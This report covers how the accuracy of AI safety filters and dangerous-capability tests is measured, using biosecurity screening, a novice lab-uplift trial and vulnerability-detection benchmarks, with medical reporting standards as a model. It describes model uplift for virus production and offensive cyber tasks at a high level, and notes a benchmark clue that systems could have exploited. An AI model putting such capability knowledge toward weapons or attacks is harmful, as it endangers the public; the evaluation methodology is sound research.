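Filters seem to make their mistakes near the boundary between harmful and harmless. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested BioSafe-Guard, a filter for models that generate biological sequences. Its three false alarms were on a tick protein used in research on blood clotting, an antimicrobial peptide, and a bacterial protein that scientists study to understand inflammation. The harmful items it missed were similarly ambiguous. As in Usher-Smith and colleagues' simulation, measured accuracy will depend on how many cases lie close to the threshold,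 and a benchmark of blatant requests and small talk would have hardly any.

Waiting for later evidence would help less in biology than it does with code. A company could read a random sample of the conversations its filter passed, but a student and someone planning an attack can write the same words. The reviewer would be judging whether the text is dangerous, which is easier to determine than what the user meant to do with it.

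### Questions with known answers

The best-known test of what models know about dangerous biology, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a recent language model, reports that experts scored 21.1% on the questions without images and places Beam among the highest-scoring models.

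These questions are hard, so the VCT does not make models look better than they are in the way that advanced tumours did for CEA. Its items can still be unrepresentative. The Beam results cover only 107 of the 279 questions, because the other 172 include images, and according to the report, the score should not be treated as a result for the full test. Laboratory work routinely involves judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and a text-only score provides little evidence of whether a model can help with that.

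A newer test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because someone might use them as weapons, so its subject matter is closer to the threat. Like the VCT, it measures knowledge of methods and troubleshooting and doesn't require anyone to do an experiment.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what people could do with a model's help. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Participants received four hours of training in how to use language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The developers' safety filters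 were off. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring RNA. Together these resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a type used in gene therapy and not known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

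The main outcome was completion of the three middle tasks. Four people with the models completed them (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The difference was not significant, but the interval is wide enough to be compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

The secondary outcomes lean towards a modest benefit:

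| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks completed | 5.2% | 6.6% | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell growing completed, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | Ratio 1.25, P = 0.059 |
| Cell growing completed, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | Ratio 1.28, P = 0.025 |
| Success on a typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | Ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

People with the models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks after the first, and a larger share of people with the models reached every step except the final one in assembling DNA. None of the other tasks showed a significant difference in success.

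Each of these results has a weakness. The comparison of regular attenders leaves out 25 of the 153 people, so the groups are no longer purely random, and it is one of several comparisons, any of which could have reached significance by chance. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished. That analysis gives an 85.5% probability that models help on a typical task of this kind, and its Bayesian interval makes a gain of more than 2.6 times unlikely.

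The trial was too small for the completion rates it observed. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result was therefore not statistically significant, but it doesn't show that models made no difference.

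### Unrepresentative questions or a different skill

Hong and colleagues chose the models for their high scores on the VCT and similar tests, on which leading models were already outperforming experts. The gap between those scores and the trial results is a different problem from spectrum bias. Spectrum bias comes from the wrong mix of cases, and the right mix would remove it, but no mix of items can fix a test that measures something other than what the evaluator wants to know.

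A hypothetical example shows how spectrum bias differs from the gap between answering questions and doing laboratory work. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of questions about procedures and 30% of questions about designing DNA. It scores 75% on a benchmark with nine procedure questions for every design question. If both kinds come up equally often in laboratory work, the right score is 55%, and the 20-point difference is spectrum bias. Now suppose that a novice who gets a correct answer carries it out successfully only half the time. The success rate is then 27.5%. Reweighting the benchmark's questions cannot measure this rate, because the benchmark doesn't test whether anyone can carry out the answers. If novices using only the internet succeed 25% of the time, the model has raised their success rate from 25% to 27.5%, a relative increase of a tenth.

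The trial has evidence of both problems, but spectrum bias better explains what happened with DNA assembly. Participants' chat records show that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. People with the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. A written test could include more questions of this type, and the models' scores would presumably fall.

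The wording of the questions could also cause spectrum bias. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, but a novice may not know which facts are relevant or which follow-up question to ask. Evaluators could partly correct for this by testing models on questions from real novices. They still wouldn't learn whether a novice can recognise a wrong answer, because that depends on the person using the model.

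Other results suggest that the two tests measure different things. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. Heavier users of the models were not significantly more successful at growing cells. The trial also compared model users with people who had the internet, where many of the answers are already available. A benchmark score includes no such comparison, so a model could score perfectly and still provide only a small benefit.

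Hands-on skill does not fully explain the gap, however. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. The researchers had expected this task to be difficult, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The models did not raise the completion rate for assembling DNA, although more of that work can be done on paper. If the gap were simply between knowledge and manual skill, we would expect the models to help more with assembling DNA than with growing cells.

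The data are insufficient to calculate how much each cause contributes to the gap. Most of it probably comes from measuring different things, since a model's answers and a novice's gain over using the internet would differ even if the questions were perfectly representative. A smaller part comes from wrong answers about DNA assembly, which better questions could reveal. Chance accounts for an unknown share, because the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

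The trial also has a selected sample. Its participants were novices who worked alone, while a real group might include a trained biologist who could make much better use of a model. Four in ten participants with access to the models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require anyone to combine the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

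Developers have also replaced the models used in most of the trial, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with much more capable ones. The results are a baseline for mid-2025, and the benefit to novices could be considerably larger now.

### Why field sensitivity is unknown

Later discoveries in curl revealed some of what the May scan had missed, but biology has almost no comparable discoveries. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News.

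With no actual positives, sensitivity is undefined, and a handful would not help much. If three people had tried to order a dangerous sequence and a supplier had caught all three, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend down to 29%. An attempt that got through might also stay secret, so the known attempts would mainly be the ones somebody caught.

The lack of cases is good news, but it means evaluators have to rely on proxies, each of which differs from the real threat in some way.

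| What evaluators want to know | Proxy | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Does screening catch orders from people who intend harm? | Fragments of regulated pathogens | New hazards may not resemble listed ones |
| Does screening catch redesigned toxins that work? | Designs that computer models judge likely to work | Some of the designs are probably inactive |
| Do redesigned toxins keep their activity? | Safe proteins that researchers redesign and test | Toxins may respond differently to redesign |
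| Does a filter catch people seeking weapons? | Requests generated from a written definition | Real requests may be vaguer |
| Can a model help someone make a dangerous virus? | Exam questions, or novices producing a harmless virus | Exams omit the practical work, and the trial omitted obtaining materials |

Several proxies are more informative than one, provided that they have different weaknesses. For example, Ikonomova and colleagues used laboratory work to check an assumption that Wittmann and colleagues could not test on a computer. Agreement between proxies with the same weakness adds little, because two written tests, for instance, can miss the same practical obstacles.

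### Known positives as an early warning

Someone who takes a precautionary view could accept all of this and still defend the tests. They could argue that waiting for real cases would be reckless when a pandemic is possible, and that an early warning is useful even if it exaggerates the danger. A written test is also easy enough to run on every new model. The trial took eight weeks and 153 people, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before it ended. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after the last session.

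Evaluators have good reason to use a written test as a first stage. If a model cannot answer questions about virology, it probably cannot guide a novice through the work either, so evaluators can save the expensive trial for models that score well. Case-control studies have the same use in medicine. But this works only if nearly every model able to give dangerous help would also score well. A text-only test would miss a model that was poor at written questions but good at interpreting photographs of cells.

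A high score on known threats is a reason for concern about a model but only weak reassurance about a screening tool. A tool that misses many listed pathogens needs repair immediately, so failing the NIST test is informative. Passing it is a minimum requirement, because the redesigned proteins showed that a tool could recognise nearly all the originals and still miss most of the variants.

An early-warning test also has to be able to return a negative result for models that are not dangerous. Once every leading model outscores the experts, a threshold set at the experts' level no longer distinguishes a model that could help a novice from one that could not. Companies can treat every such model as dangerous, which is cautious but subjects legitimate biologists to filters and refusals. Otherwise they need a harder test or a new trial, and a harder written test would still leave out the laboratory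 work.

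## Evaluation designs that measure real-world detection

Five designs can measure detection more realistically than testing on a set of known positives. All need a fixed target population, such as every function in one release of a program, and a written standard for what counts as positive. They differ mainly in how the evaluator learns which items are positive.

| Design | How the evaluator identifies positives | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
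|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective scan | Assessors check new commits or orders | Sensitivity, specificity, precision and prevalence | Positives are rare, so it needs a great many items |
| Frozen codebase | Other people disclose flaws later | The share of later disclosures that the detector had flagged | It is slow, and depends on where people look |
| Planted flaws | The evaluator inserts them | Sensitivity to flaws of the planted kind | Planted flaws may not resemble real ones |
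| Case-control sample with known fractions | Experts have already reviewed the population | All four measures, after reweighting | Flaws that the experts missed count as safe code |
| Two-stage check | Reviewers check random samples of flagged and cleared items | All four measures | Very few missed flaws turn up in the sample |

### New commits and orders

A prospective scan is the closest equivalent of a medical cohort study. The evaluator fixes the detector and its alarm threshold, chooses a start date, and collects every commit made to a project, or every order a DNA supplier receives, after that date. The detector classifies each item, and someone outside the review holds the results. Assessors then judge every item, or a random sample, without seeing the detector's results.

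Knowing the verdict could sway the assessors, which would inflate both sensitivity and specificity. Kohn and colleagues call this incorporation bias. In one of their examples, two cardiologists decided which patients had heart failure from medical records that included chest X-rays. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was then the best clinical predictor of heart failure, but this only showed that the cardiologists had relied on it.

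Hiding the model's verdict from assessors is awkward with code, because the model's report of a flaw is often the quickest way to understand it. Assessors can record a judgement from the code alone, then read the report and record a second one. The person holding the verdicts should then pass any serious finding to the project's maintainers, so that the study doesn't leave real flaws unfixed.

The main obstacle is that positive cases are rare. If one commit in 500 introduced a vulnerability, an evaluator would need about 50,000 commits to collect 100 positives. Controlled sequences made up about 0.25% of the DNA orders that SecureDNA screened, so collecting 100 of them would take about 40,000 orders. No practical number of orders would yield 100 orders from people who intend harm.

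### A frozen release and later disclosures

Here the evaluator saves one release of a program, runs the detector on it, and stores the complete output so that nobody can change it. After a period fixed in advance, the evaluator lists the vulnerabilities that people have disclosed in that release and counts how many the detector flagged. The result depends on the length of the period, as the curl figures showed.

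The list should leave out flaws that became public only because the detector's owner reported them, since the detector would score 100% on those. The remaining flaws still over-represent the kinds that people look for. The design is more reliable for comparing detectors. If two detectors scan the same release on the same day and one flags twice as many of the flaws that outsiders later disclose, that detector is probably more sensitive, even though neither's true sensitivity is known.

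### Planted flaws in DARPA's competition

Planting flaws in real software avoids the wait. The evaluator writes flaws modelled on real ones, inserts them into working projects, runs the detector on all the code and counts the planted flaws it finds. Someone also has to check the other findings, because some will be real flaws that were already there.

The largest example is the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven automated systems searched C and Java projects for about 143 hours. DARPA says the organisers put 70 flaws into 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the teams together found 54 of the flaws (77%) and patched 43. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts 63 planted flaws because it leaves out five challenges that the organisers did not score. The 86% that Aggarwal and Singh report is probably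 54 out of 63. Both percentages combine the findings of all seven systems, so neither is the sensitivity of any one system.

DARPA reports 18 previously unknown flaws, while Zhang and colleagues report 25, in ten projects. If the teams had found real flaws at the same 77% rate as planted ones, 18 real flaws found would imply about 23 in total. The count of 25 already exceeds that total, although the two sources may have counted differently.

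There are several reasons to doubt that the planted flaws resembled real ones. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. The organisers had made some of these easy on purpose, to test how well the systems could patch them. Five of the flaws were the same mistake repeated within one function. Of the 63, 40 were in C, compared with 6 of the 18 real flaws that DARPA reports.

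Planting flaws can also leave clues. In 32 of the 48 scored challenges, the systems had to examine a set of recent changes instead of a whole codebase. Sets with a planted flaw had 163 to 1,407 changed lines, while those without one had from about 3,200 to more than a million. A system could have used size alone to guess which sets had a planted flaw, though there is no evidence that any did.

The competition provides little information about false alarms. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it, and incorrect submissions reduced its score only slightly. A team that was wrong half the time on a challenge lost about 6% of its points for that challenge. Eight challenges had no planted flaw, but they could not serve as clean controls because the organisers included them for finding unknown flaws. Some misses were also unrelated to detection ability,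 since two of the leading systems stopped working partway through.

### Case-control samples with known fractions

Suppose experts have reviewed all 100,000 functions in a project and confirmed that 100 are vulnerable. Running an expensive detector on everything would be wasteful, so an evaluator takes all 100 vulnerable functions and a random 1,000 of the other 99,900. Each function then gets a weight:

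weight = 1 / (its chance of entering the sample)

Each vulnerable function has a weight of 1 and each safe one a weight of 99.9. If the detector flags 80 of the vulnerable functions and 10 of the safe ones, its precision in the sample is 80 out of 90, or 89%. But the ten false alarms represent about 999 in the whole project, so the precision there is 80 out of 1,079, or 7%. Because this estimate is based on only ten false alarms, its 95% interval is wide, from about 4% to 14%.

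The same approach works for several kinds of control if the evaluator knows the sampling fraction for each. For each vulnerable method (the Java term for a function), *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) drew three safe methods from the same file, two from elsewhere in the project and one from a random project. This over-represents code close to a flaw. To correct for it, the evaluator would also need to know how many methods each file and project contained.

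*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* shows how weighting can change a result. Agreement with Codex's labels was 94.36% in a sample that included a much larger share of the "true" labels than of the far more common "false" ones. Weighting the sample to match the full set of labels raised agreement to 98.16%, so the "false" labels must have been more reliable.

Weights can't correct for flaws that the experts missed, so the design works for a fully reviewed population but not for a list of published vulnerabilities.

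### A two-stage check of 100,000 functions

If nobody has reviewed the code, an evaluator can run the detector on all of it and then have experts check random samples of what it flagged and what it cleared. These samples give precision directly, but as Kohn and colleagues explain, calculating sensitivity also requires knowing how common each verdict is, which the evaluator can count from the full scan.

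Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 functions and clears the other 99,000. The evaluator randomly samples 400 flagged functions and 3,000 cleared ones, shuffles them together and hides the detector's verdicts from the reviewers. Reviewers with access to the whole repository judge each function by a standard written beforehand. They find 32 real flaws among the flagged functions and one among the cleared ones.

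| Group | Functions | Checked | Flawed | Weight | Estimated flawed functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 400 | 32 | 2.5 | 80 |
| Cleared | 99,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,400 | 33 | – | 113 |

Weighting the samples, as in the Begg and Greenes correction, lowers the estimated sensitivity from 97% to 71% (80 of 113). Precision is 8%, specificity is 99.1%, and about 0.11% of functions are vulnerable.

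The interval for sensitivity has to allow for chance in both samples. Giving each group a 97.5% interval ensures at least 95% confidence in the two together. These intervals run from 56 to 104 flawed functions in the flagged group and from 1 to about 211 in the cleared group. Sensitivity could then be as low as 56 out of 267 (21%) or as high as 104 out of 105 (99%). So after 3,400 checks, the evaluator has good estimates of precision and specificity, but sensitivity is still almost unknown.

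Finding no flaws among the cleared functions would help, but less than one might expect. If a share p of them are flawed, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, which gives the "rule of three":

upper 95% limit on p = 3 / n

If an evaluator checks about 3,000 cleared functions and finds no flaws, they can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are flawed. But across 99,000 cleared functions, that rate still allows for up to about 99 missed flaws. If the detector caught 80, its sensitivity could be as low as 45%. To show that sensitivity was at least 90%, reviewers would need to check about 28,000 cleared functions and find no flaws. At 25 minutes each, the pace of the project-scale researchers, 3,000 checks take 1,250 hours and 28,000 take nearly 12,000.

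Reviewers will also overlook some flaws. If they miss the same share in flagged and unflagged functions, the sensitivity estimate doesn't change, because the 80 and the 113 shrink by the same proportion. If they can see the detector's reports, they will probably miss fewer flaws in the flagged functions, which makes the detector look more sensitive than it is. The evaluator can measure the reviewers' own sensitivity by including a few known flaws in the code they review.

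Narrowing the target population takes less work than checking more functions. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a scanner that keeps only functions an outsider's input can reach. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it kept 390 of 15,232 functions. At the same ratio, our 100,000 functions would shrink to about 2,560, and reviewers could check all of them in less time than the 3,400 checks above would take. The resulting sensitivity would have no sampling error, but it would apply only to flaws in those functions. A filter that looks for entry points inside the repository could also discard code that attackers can reach, because they usually reach a library like OpenSSL through other programs. Checking a random sample of the discarded functions would help show whether this had happened.

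### Varying the scope on purpose

Semgrep's tests on the FreeBSD flaw showed how much a score can depend on scope. An evaluator can turn this into a measurement by testing the same model on the same flaws at several levels of difficulty. Suppose a model gets 100 flaws at each level:

| What the model receives | Flaws found | Share of the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| The function and a description of the flaw | 90 | – |
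| The function alone | 75 | 83% |
| The whole file | 60 | 80% |
| The whole repository | 18 | 30% |

This model misses most of the flaws when it has to search the repository for them, so better search would help it more than better analysis of single functions. The comparison is fair only if the prompt's wording, the standard for success and the total budget stay the same. The evaluator should also run the repaired code at every level to see whether the false alarm rate changes.

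*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds such levels into a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws from 188 projects. An agent has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.4% of the flaws when given the codebase and a description, and on 3.5% without the description. Current models are much stronger, so the ratio between the two rates is more informative than either rate. The lower rate also understates discovery, because it ignores any other flaw the agent finds. While trying to reproduce known flaws, the agents also found nine that nobody had reported.

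The hints that raise scores most can differ by task. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), GPT-5.5 succeeded in 19% of single attempts to attack websites without hints, and in 36% when it knew which web addresses were vulnerable. Across all models, knowing the addresses raised the best-of-three score by 12 percentage points, and further hints added only 3. For attacks deeper inside a network, a map of the network added nothing on average, but hints about the flaws added 13 points.

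Information about a project can affect detection as much as the amount of code does. In the project-scale study, telling Codex which functions in each project allocate and release memory raised its recall on memory leaks from 68% to 90%. The same information raised Claude Code's recall from 80% to 96%. Both agents still had to search the repository, so many of their earlier misses came from not recognising a project's own memory functions.

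Large repositories do not always make detection harder. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can tell if a known vulnerability in a component affects the program that uses it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 still had F1 scores of about 85% in the largest repositories, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 83% in the smallest to 71% in the largest. These agents were told which vulnerability to look for, which is a different task from searching for any flaw. *Antares* (2026), which tests how well models locate the files involved in a flaw, reports that performance collapses when there are five or more such files. Evaluators should therefore separately vary the size of the code, the hints and the number of files involved in the flaw.

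Reliability can also change with scope. Armillotta and colleagues ran each system three times. When their own system found a flaw, it did so in more than 85% of its runs on average, compared with under 60% for general agents. An evaluator who runs each level of scope only once could mistake this variation between runs for an effect of scope.

### Flaws the model may have seen in training

A model may recognise a published vulnerability because its training data included the advisory or the fix. A high score could then come partly from memory, which would not help the model find an unknown flaw. Korda and Evron cite an analysis of software benchmarks in which pass rates were up to 4.9 times higher on leaked items. They also point out that file names in the Juliet Test Suite, an older benchmark, reveal the type of flaw.

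The usual check for memorization is to compare a model's success rates on flaws disclosed before and after its training cut-off. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference for any of four models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 11.9% of flaws from before its cut-off and 12.5% of later ones. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7% of earlier flaws and 5.6% of later ones, but there were only 142 later flaws, and the 95% interval for the drop runs from roughly zero to 8 points. Memorization could therefore explain much of GPT-4.1's score or none of it.

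Szolnoki and Antal ask users of their benchmark to report one score for all test items and another for items published after the model's cut-off. F1 was higher on the later items for six of the eight large models they tested, unchanged for one and slightly lower for one. This is some evidence against memorisation, but F1 also depends on the share of vulnerable items, which may differ between the two sets.

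Dates are imperfect in other ways too. Recent flaws may be harder or easier than old ones for reasons unrelated to memory, especially now that AI tools find so many of them. *PentestEval* (2025) groups undisclosed flaws with those disclosed after the cut-off. This makes sense for testing memory but mixes different kinds of cases. A fix may also be public for weeks before the advisory, so the date of the fix is safer to use. An agent with internet access can look up an advisory from any date. The project-scale researchers turned off internet search for this reason, and 21 of their 24 live projects were at versions later than the models' cut-offs. Nobody had published the answers for those versions, though most of the code in them could still be old.

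Detectors that researchers train themselves also score too high when similar code appears in both the training and test sets. UniXcoder's F1 on JavaVulBench was 0.45 when Szolnoki and Antal divided the methods at random, 0.30 when no project appeared in both sets, and 0.17 when the test flaws were newer than the training ones.

### What known-positive tests are good for

Each of the five designs requires a lot of expert time, a long wait or carefully made flaws. A known-positive test can run overnight, and again after every change to the detector. In one such test, *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten small models on 95 published flaws that AISLE's systems had found in eight projects. Each model received the files that contained the flaw, and a larger model judged the findings without being told which model had written them. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws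 in four passes.

Simecek and colleagues, who work for or with AISLE, say that the benchmark measures recall when the right files are supplied, not precision or search of a whole repository. Within those limits, its results are useful for deciding how to build a scanner. Giving the models a security briefing raised the number of successes only from 493 to 514 out of 950, while the number of separate findings to review rose from 1,664 to 2,088. Running four passes instead of one found 12 to 20 more flaws per model. Twelve passes split between three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of the best model found 65 for $128.

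The same data show why a regression test, which checks that a new version has not got worse, needs repeated runs. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw, it did so in only some of its four passes, so if a new version misses a flaw the old one caught, the difference may be due to chance.

Known-positive tests can also show that a model fails even with help. If a model can't recognise a flaw when given a hint, several attempts and the function that contains it, it is unlikely to find that flaw in a whole repository. This inference holds only if the function contains enough information to identify the flaw. In HoF-Bench, nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed with the briefing were in C code, where Simecek and colleagues suspect that the evidence often lies outside the files supplied.

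| Result | Conclusion it can support | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| High score | The model can recognise flaws of this kind when someone points to the code | It also clears the repaired versions, and the flaws are newer than its training data |
| High score | The detector will find most such flaws in the field | The cases match those in the field, and the test includes the search |
| Low score | The model will miss most such flaws in the field | The code supplied was sufficient, and the model had several attempts and a reasonable prompt |
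| Lower score than the previous version | The detector has got worse at these cases | Both versions had the same items and enough runs to rule out chance |

People most often want to draw the conclusion in the second row, but known-positive tests seldom meet its conditions. A low score is often more informative, but only about the set-up the evaluator tried. A better prompt or a tool that fetches related code could change the result, so a low score is weak evidence that a model is safe to release.

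Medical researchers deal with this by evaluating tests in phases. They first ask whether results differ between people who clearly have the disease and people who clearly do not. If so, they measure accuracy among patients whom doctors would actually test. Finally, they ask whether patients who get the test do better. Kohn and colleagues note that an accurate test is mainly useful if it leads to effective treatment.

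Known-positive tests belong in the first phase. The five designs are attempts at the second, with varying success. For a vulnerability scanner, a third-phase study would test whether projects that use it suffer fewer successful attacks. For a model's knowledge of biology, the trial by Hong and colleagues was close to a third-phase study.

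## What a cyber or biology capability report should state

A reader can detect spectrum bias or verification bias only if the evaluators report how they chose their cases and who checked them. Medical researchers have had a checklist for this since 2003, when about two dozen journals published STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), has 30 items. *STARD 2015* notes that sensitivity and specificity are "not fixed test properties", so a report that omits the setting is incomplete.

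### What medicine requires

Under STARD, investigators have to report how they identified eligible people, for example from symptoms, earlier test results or a registry. They also have to report how severe the disease was in the people who had it and what other conditions the rest had. With those details and the test's results for each group, a reader can reweight the figures to fit a different clinic.

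Under other items, investigators describe the reference standard in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and state whether the people applying it knew the test result. They then cross-tabulate the test and reference standard results in a two-by-two table and draw a flow diagram. According to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy*, the diagram shows which patients the investigators excluded and why, how many remained at each stage, and the distribution of test results. Partial verification is hard to hide in such a diagram because it shows where patients who never had the reference standard drop out.

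Anthropic's dashboard is close to a STARD diagram, since it tracks findings from candidate to patch. But it starts with what the models flagged, whereas a STARD diagram starts with everyone eligible for the test.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the list to AI systems that diagnose patients. It added or modified 18 items after a process that involved more than 240 people. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes new items on who labelled the data and how any outside dataset differs from the training data. Item 28, also new, comes close to describing spectrum bias, because it covers whether the data match what one would expect in the population that will use the system.

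STARD covers what a study should report, while reviewers use a separate tool, QUADAS, to judge how far a study's design may have biased its results. Its second version has four domains: patient selection, index test (the test under study), reference standard, and flow and timing. *Liquid biopsies for the diagnosis of early-stage gastric cancer*, for example, applied them to 16 studies and rated most at low risk of bias, but one at high risk for patient selection and another at high risk for flow and timing. In a cyber evaluation, the four domains would be the choice of vulnerable and safe code, the model with its prompt, the method for deciding whether a flaw is real, and the choice of findings to review.

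The third version of QUADAS came out in February 2026. The University of Bristol lists its domains as participants, index test, target condition and analysis. Reviewers begin by defining the ideal accuracy trial for their question. Rutjes (2026) explains in *QUADAS-3* that reviewers now judge each estimate instead of each study. That suits AI evaluations, where one test can produce both a sound estimate and a misleading one. For instance, a paired benchmark may estimate sensitivity well but underestimate specificity on ordinary code.

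### Whether checklists improve reports

STARD has helped only slightly. Bossuyt and colleagues report that studies covered 1.4 more items on average (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2) after the 25-item 2003 version. This figure comes from comparing studies over time, so general improvements in research practice could account for some of it.

Reports of diagnostic accuracy studies still have many gaps. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound, which reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 STARD items. Only five of the studies cited STARD. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* found similar problems in medical AI, with the developers of many tests giving too few figures to reconstruct the two-by-two table.

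Full compliance with the reporting checklist would improve a study's report but not its design. A study that compares gravely ill patients with healthy volunteers can satisfy all 30 items and still exaggerate a test's accuracy, although a careful reader could tell from the report.

### What AI standards require

The closest AI equivalent is STREAM, a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations, then set out the standard's 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The table compares STREAM's wording with that of the medical checklists on the points that matter most for known-positive evaluations.

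| Topic | STARD 2015 and STARD-AI | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sample selection | "Whether participants formed a consecutive, random, or convenience series" | "how the item subset was chosen", if evaluators used only part of a test |
| Controls | "Distribution of alternative diagnoses in those without the target condition" | No criterion on harmless cases |
| Prevalence | No separate item in STARD 2015; STARD-AI adds whether datasets "represent the distribution of the target condition" | No criterion |
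| Verification | "How missing data on the index test and reference standard were handled" | "whether any validation or quality control measures were taken for the grading materials" |
| Results | "Cross tabulation of the index test results" by the reference standard | Summary statistics, with a measure of uncertainty |

The gaps in STREAM are reasonable given its purpose. It covers question sets, which usually have no harmless cases for a model to identify as harmless, so prevalence and predictive value do not apply. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward to extend STREAM to cybersecurity. That may be true for written cyber tests, but STREAM would need new criteria for controls, prevalence and unflagged items to cover a vulnerability scanner or a DNA screening tool.

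STREAM gives stronger guidance than STARD on interpreting scores. Under STREAM, evaluators should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those thresholds before the test. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues treat a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, as strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill, and a higher score as only weak evidence that it has the skill.

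In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three company reports with STREAM, which all three researchers had helped write. The reports were OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, but none met the other seven. No report gave an example question, full details of how the company prompted and ran the model, or a concrete result that would have refuted its conclusions. The companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so these gaps are not violations. The researchers picked reports with unusually detailed documentation, which suggests that a typical report at the time omitted more.

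In one of their examples, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which would suggest no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's developers later ran the harder version, in which the model has to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version may have been too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI stated the format, but a reader would have needed an explanation of how it affected the scores to interpret the tie.

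Leaving out comparisons can also mislead readers. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the VCT.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. The network defines external validity as whether results from test conditions generalise to real-world conditions. By that definition, a function-level score would lack external validity if a company quoted it as its scanner's performance on whole codebases.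 But a reader cannot work out from this principle alone which figures to look for.

In its own, more specific guidance, the network asks evaluators to consider "coverage across the space of relevant tasks" and to validate automated scoring "against human judgements on a representative sample". Using a representative sample would prevent evaluators from checking only the most convincing results. However, the guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it does not fully cover agents that use tools over many steps, as many vulnerability scanners do.

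It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft that covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. In August, NIST (2026) sought comments on a further draft, AI 200-2.

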